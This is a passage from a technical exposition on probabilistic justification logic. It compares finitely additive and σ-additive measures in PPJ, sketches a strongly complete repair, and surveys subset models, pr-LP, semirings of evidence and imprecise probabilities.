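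Lehnherr and colleagues also consider protocols with repeated rounds. Reasons in these protocols are always correct, so α is true whenever a round justifies it. If n independent rounds each justify α with probability at least 1 − r, then α has probability at least 1 − rⁿ. With r = 1/3, five rounds give at least 242/243, or about 99.6%. They restrict the analysis to finitely many rounds because their measure isn't σ-additive. But the bound still holds in the limit, because [α] is a single event with probability at least 1 − rⁿ for every n. σ-additivity matters for a different event, that at least one of infinitely many rounds justifies α.

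### PPJ: the system is too weak

PPJ allows nested probabilities, so its language contains the set Σ, which has a finitely additive model but no σ-additive one. We can turn the finitely additive model into a model of PPJ by letting every term justify every formula at every world. This trivially satisfies the conditions on evidence functions, and it is allowed in PPJ because a term can justify a false formula. Every set of worlds is measurable in the ultrafilter version of the model, so every formula defines an event. Σ is true at world 0 and PPJ is sound for such models, so no contradiction is derivable from Σ in PPJ.

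The proof that Σ has no σ-additive model uses only the events [E], [C₁], [C₂], … and the σ-additivity of the measure at one world, not evidence functions. Because Σ has no σ-additive model, it entails a contradiction over σ-additive models. PPJ cannot derive a contradiction from Σ, so it is not strongly complete for these models.

The same failure can occur with reasons. Let n again be Anna's newspaper report, and replace p by n:α throughout Σ. To obtain a finitely additive model, let every term justify everything at world 0 and only what the conditions require at every other world. Then n:α, like p before, is true only at world 0.

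PPJ remains complete for single formulas under σ-additive semantics. Kokkinis and colleagues prove that a satisfiable formula with k subformulas has a model with at most 2ᵏ worlds, and finitely additive measures on finitely many worlds are σ-additive. So if A is true in all σ-additive models, ¬A has no finitely additive model either, and PPJ proves A.

### Repairing PPJ

Ikodinović and colleagues showed that a complete system for probability logic over classical logic with σ-additive models needs the countable additivity rule, at least as a derived rule. PPJ contains this classical probability logic, so it needs the rule too. As in the classical case, we can derive it from Kozen and colleagues' Archimedean rule, which applies inside strings of probability operators.

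Let PPJ⁺ be PPJ with this stronger rule, and let T be a set of formulas that is consistent in PPJ⁺. The completeness theorem of Kozen and colleagues gives T a σ-additive model:

1. Treat each formula t:A as a new atomic proposition. There are only countably many, so T becomes a set of nested probability formulas over a countable classical language.
2. Add all the formulas about evidence that must be true at every world, namely the instances of the application and sum axioms and of axiom necessitation. For each such formula θ, also add P≥1 θ, P≥1 P≥1 θ and so on. These are all theorems of PPJ⁺, so the larger set is still consistent.
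3. By the completeness theorem, the larger set is true at a world w of some σ-additive model.
4. Keep only the worlds where all the added formulas are true, which include w. As in the lemma of Chopoghloo, Pourmahdian and Zoghifard, σ-additivity gives these worlds a total probability of 1 at every world we keep, so no formula changes its truth value.
5. At each remaining world, let t justify A if the atomic proposition for t:A is true. The added formulas guarantee that the conditions on evidence functions hold.

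PPJ⁺ is therefore strongly complete for σ-additive models, and all its formulas are finite. We need countable disjunctions to express "some round justifies α" in one formula, but we can axiomatize σ-additivity without them.

The repair changes what the logic proves but not the believer's reasons. Constants justify axioms, and terms combine reasons by modus ponens, but no term corresponds to necessitation or to a rule with infinitely many premises. PPJ already has theorems for which it supplies no reason, such as P≥1(p∨¬p). Suppose we count every formula P≥s A as true if s is at most 1/2 and false otherwise. All the probability axioms are then true and modus ponens preserves truth, but P≥1(p∨¬p) is false. If terms justify only what the conditions require, no term justifies this formula.

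So the internalization property of J fails in PPJ and in PPJ⁺. Anna can have a reason for each member of Σ without having a reason for a contradiction, even if all measures are σ-additive. Giving her a reason for a contradiction would require terms that combine infinitely many reasons. Like the ideal run, such terms could introduce infinitary conditions and destroy the compactness that the argument for PJ relies on.

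### Measuring the evidence itself

PJ and PPJ assign probabilities to formulas such as t:α. Subset models interpret terms as sets of worlds, so they can assign probabilities to the evidence itself. Lehmann and Studer (2020) point out in *Belief Expansion in Subset Models* that these sets are easy to measure, but neither that paper nor *Subset models for justification logic* defines a measure or chooses between finite and σ-additivity. Either kind of measure works, provided that the sets for all terms are measurable.

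Subset models raise a more basic problem with additivity, because they contain non-normal worlds, where the laws of logic can fail. Suppose α is true at a normal world of weight 0.6 and false at a normal world of weight 0.3, and both α and ¬α are true at a non-normal world of weight 0.1. Then α has probability 0.7 and ¬α has probability 0.4, which sum to 1.1. For the probabilities of sentences to obey even the finitely additive laws, the non-normal worlds must have total probability 0.

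*Subset models for justification logic* describes Artemov's method of aggregating evidence, which starts from finitely many claims, each supported by an event in a probability space. To find the evidence for a conclusion, we intersect the events supporting the claims in each set that entails it, and take the union of these intersections. Suppose events u₁, u₂ and u₃ support p, p→q and q, respectively. The aggregated evidence for q is (u₁∩u₂) ∪ u₃. If the events are independent with probabilities 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3, the aggregated evidence has probability 0.49 + 0.3 − 0.147 = 0.643, which is a lower bound for the probability of q.

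These calculations use only finite unions and intersections, so they need only finite additivity. With an infinite database, the choice between finite additivity and σ-additivity would matter. If exactly one of infinitely many equally likely emails supports q, the aggregated evidence from any finite number of them has probability 0, but the evidence from all of them has probability 1. Under σ-additivity, this cannot happen in a countable database, because the probabilities for larger and larger finite parts always approach the probability for the whole.

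In a separate paper, *Probabilistic Justification Logic*, Lurie (2018) defines a logic, pr-LP, without using worlds. Every sentence has a value from 0 to 1, and the value of t:α is the degree to which t supports α. Lurie proves that the values obey the laws of finitely additive probability. This holds because every axiom of classical propositional logic has a reason of degree 1, which forces every tautology to have the value 1. The degrees that a single term gives to all sentences must also form a finitely additive probability function. If the newspaper supports α to degree 0.8, it must support ¬α to degree 0.2. PJ has no such requirement, so n:α and n:¬α can both have probability 0.7.

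pr-LP assigns values only to finite sentences, so its definition assumes finite additivity and has no infinite unions to which σ-additivity could apply. If we treat formulas t:α as atomic propositions, we can use the extension theorem to represent any of these probability functions by a σ-additive measure on valuations.

In *Semirings of Evidence*, Baur and Studer (2023) interpret terms as polynomials over a semiring, a structure with an addition and a multiplication that distributes over it. Depending on the semiring, the values can represent trust, costs or probabilities. Ordinary addition doesn't suit probabilities, since 0.3 + 0.8 exceeds 1. The formula a + b − ab for independent events doesn't work either, because multiplication doesn't distribute over it. With a = b = c = 1/2, multiplying a by the combination of b and c gives 0.375, but combining ab with ac gives 0.4375. Using the maximum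 as addition gives a semiring, but then the sum of two reasons is only as strong as the stronger one. Terms are finite, so this approach involves no infinite sums, and a semiring need not obey any additivity law for disjoint events.

### Infinitesimal and imprecise probabilities

*Justification Logic with Approximate Conditional Probabilities* (Ognjanović, Savić and Studer, 2017) presents CPJ, a logic for rules with exceptions. According to Lehnherr and colleagues, approximate probabilities of this kind require measures with non-standard values. For unconditional approximate probabilities, their own logic uses finitely additive measures whose values are built from rational numbers and a fixed infinitesimal ε.

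σ-additivity in its usual form is not available for such values. Toss a fair coin until it lands heads. The probabilities of stopping at toss 1, 2, 3, … are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, and their partial sums are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, and so on. Every partial sum is below 1, but also below 1 − ε, 1 − 2ε and so on. Whatever upper bound we choose, subtracting ε gives a smaller one, so the partial sums have no least upper bound and the infinite sum has no value. The same happens with every infinite sum of positive rational probabilities.

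*Incomplete Information and Justifications* (Doder, Ognjanović and colleagues, 2022) gives a strongly complete system for upper and lower probabilities of justification formulas, with nesting. An event's upper and lower probabilities are the least upper bound and greatest lower bound of the values that a set of measures gives it. They need not be additive. If one measure gives heads probability 0.4 and the other gives it 0.6, then heads and tails each have upper probability 0.6, and these sum to 1.2. The choice between finite additivity and σ-additivity therefore concerns the measures in the set. The logic generalizes PPJ, which suggests that these measures need only be finitely additive.

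A variant of Σ shows that the choice matters here too. Suppose the statement "p has lower probability 0" has upper probability 0, and for every i the statement "p has lower probability at least 1/2ⁱ" has upper probability at most 1/2. At every world, at least one of these statements is true. A σ-additive measure in the set would give the union of the 1/2ⁱ statements probability at most 1/2 and the lower-probability-0 statement probability 0, so the whole space would have probability at most 1/2. The formulas are satisfiable with finitely additive measures, because we can use the earlier model of Σ and let the set at each world contain just the one measure.
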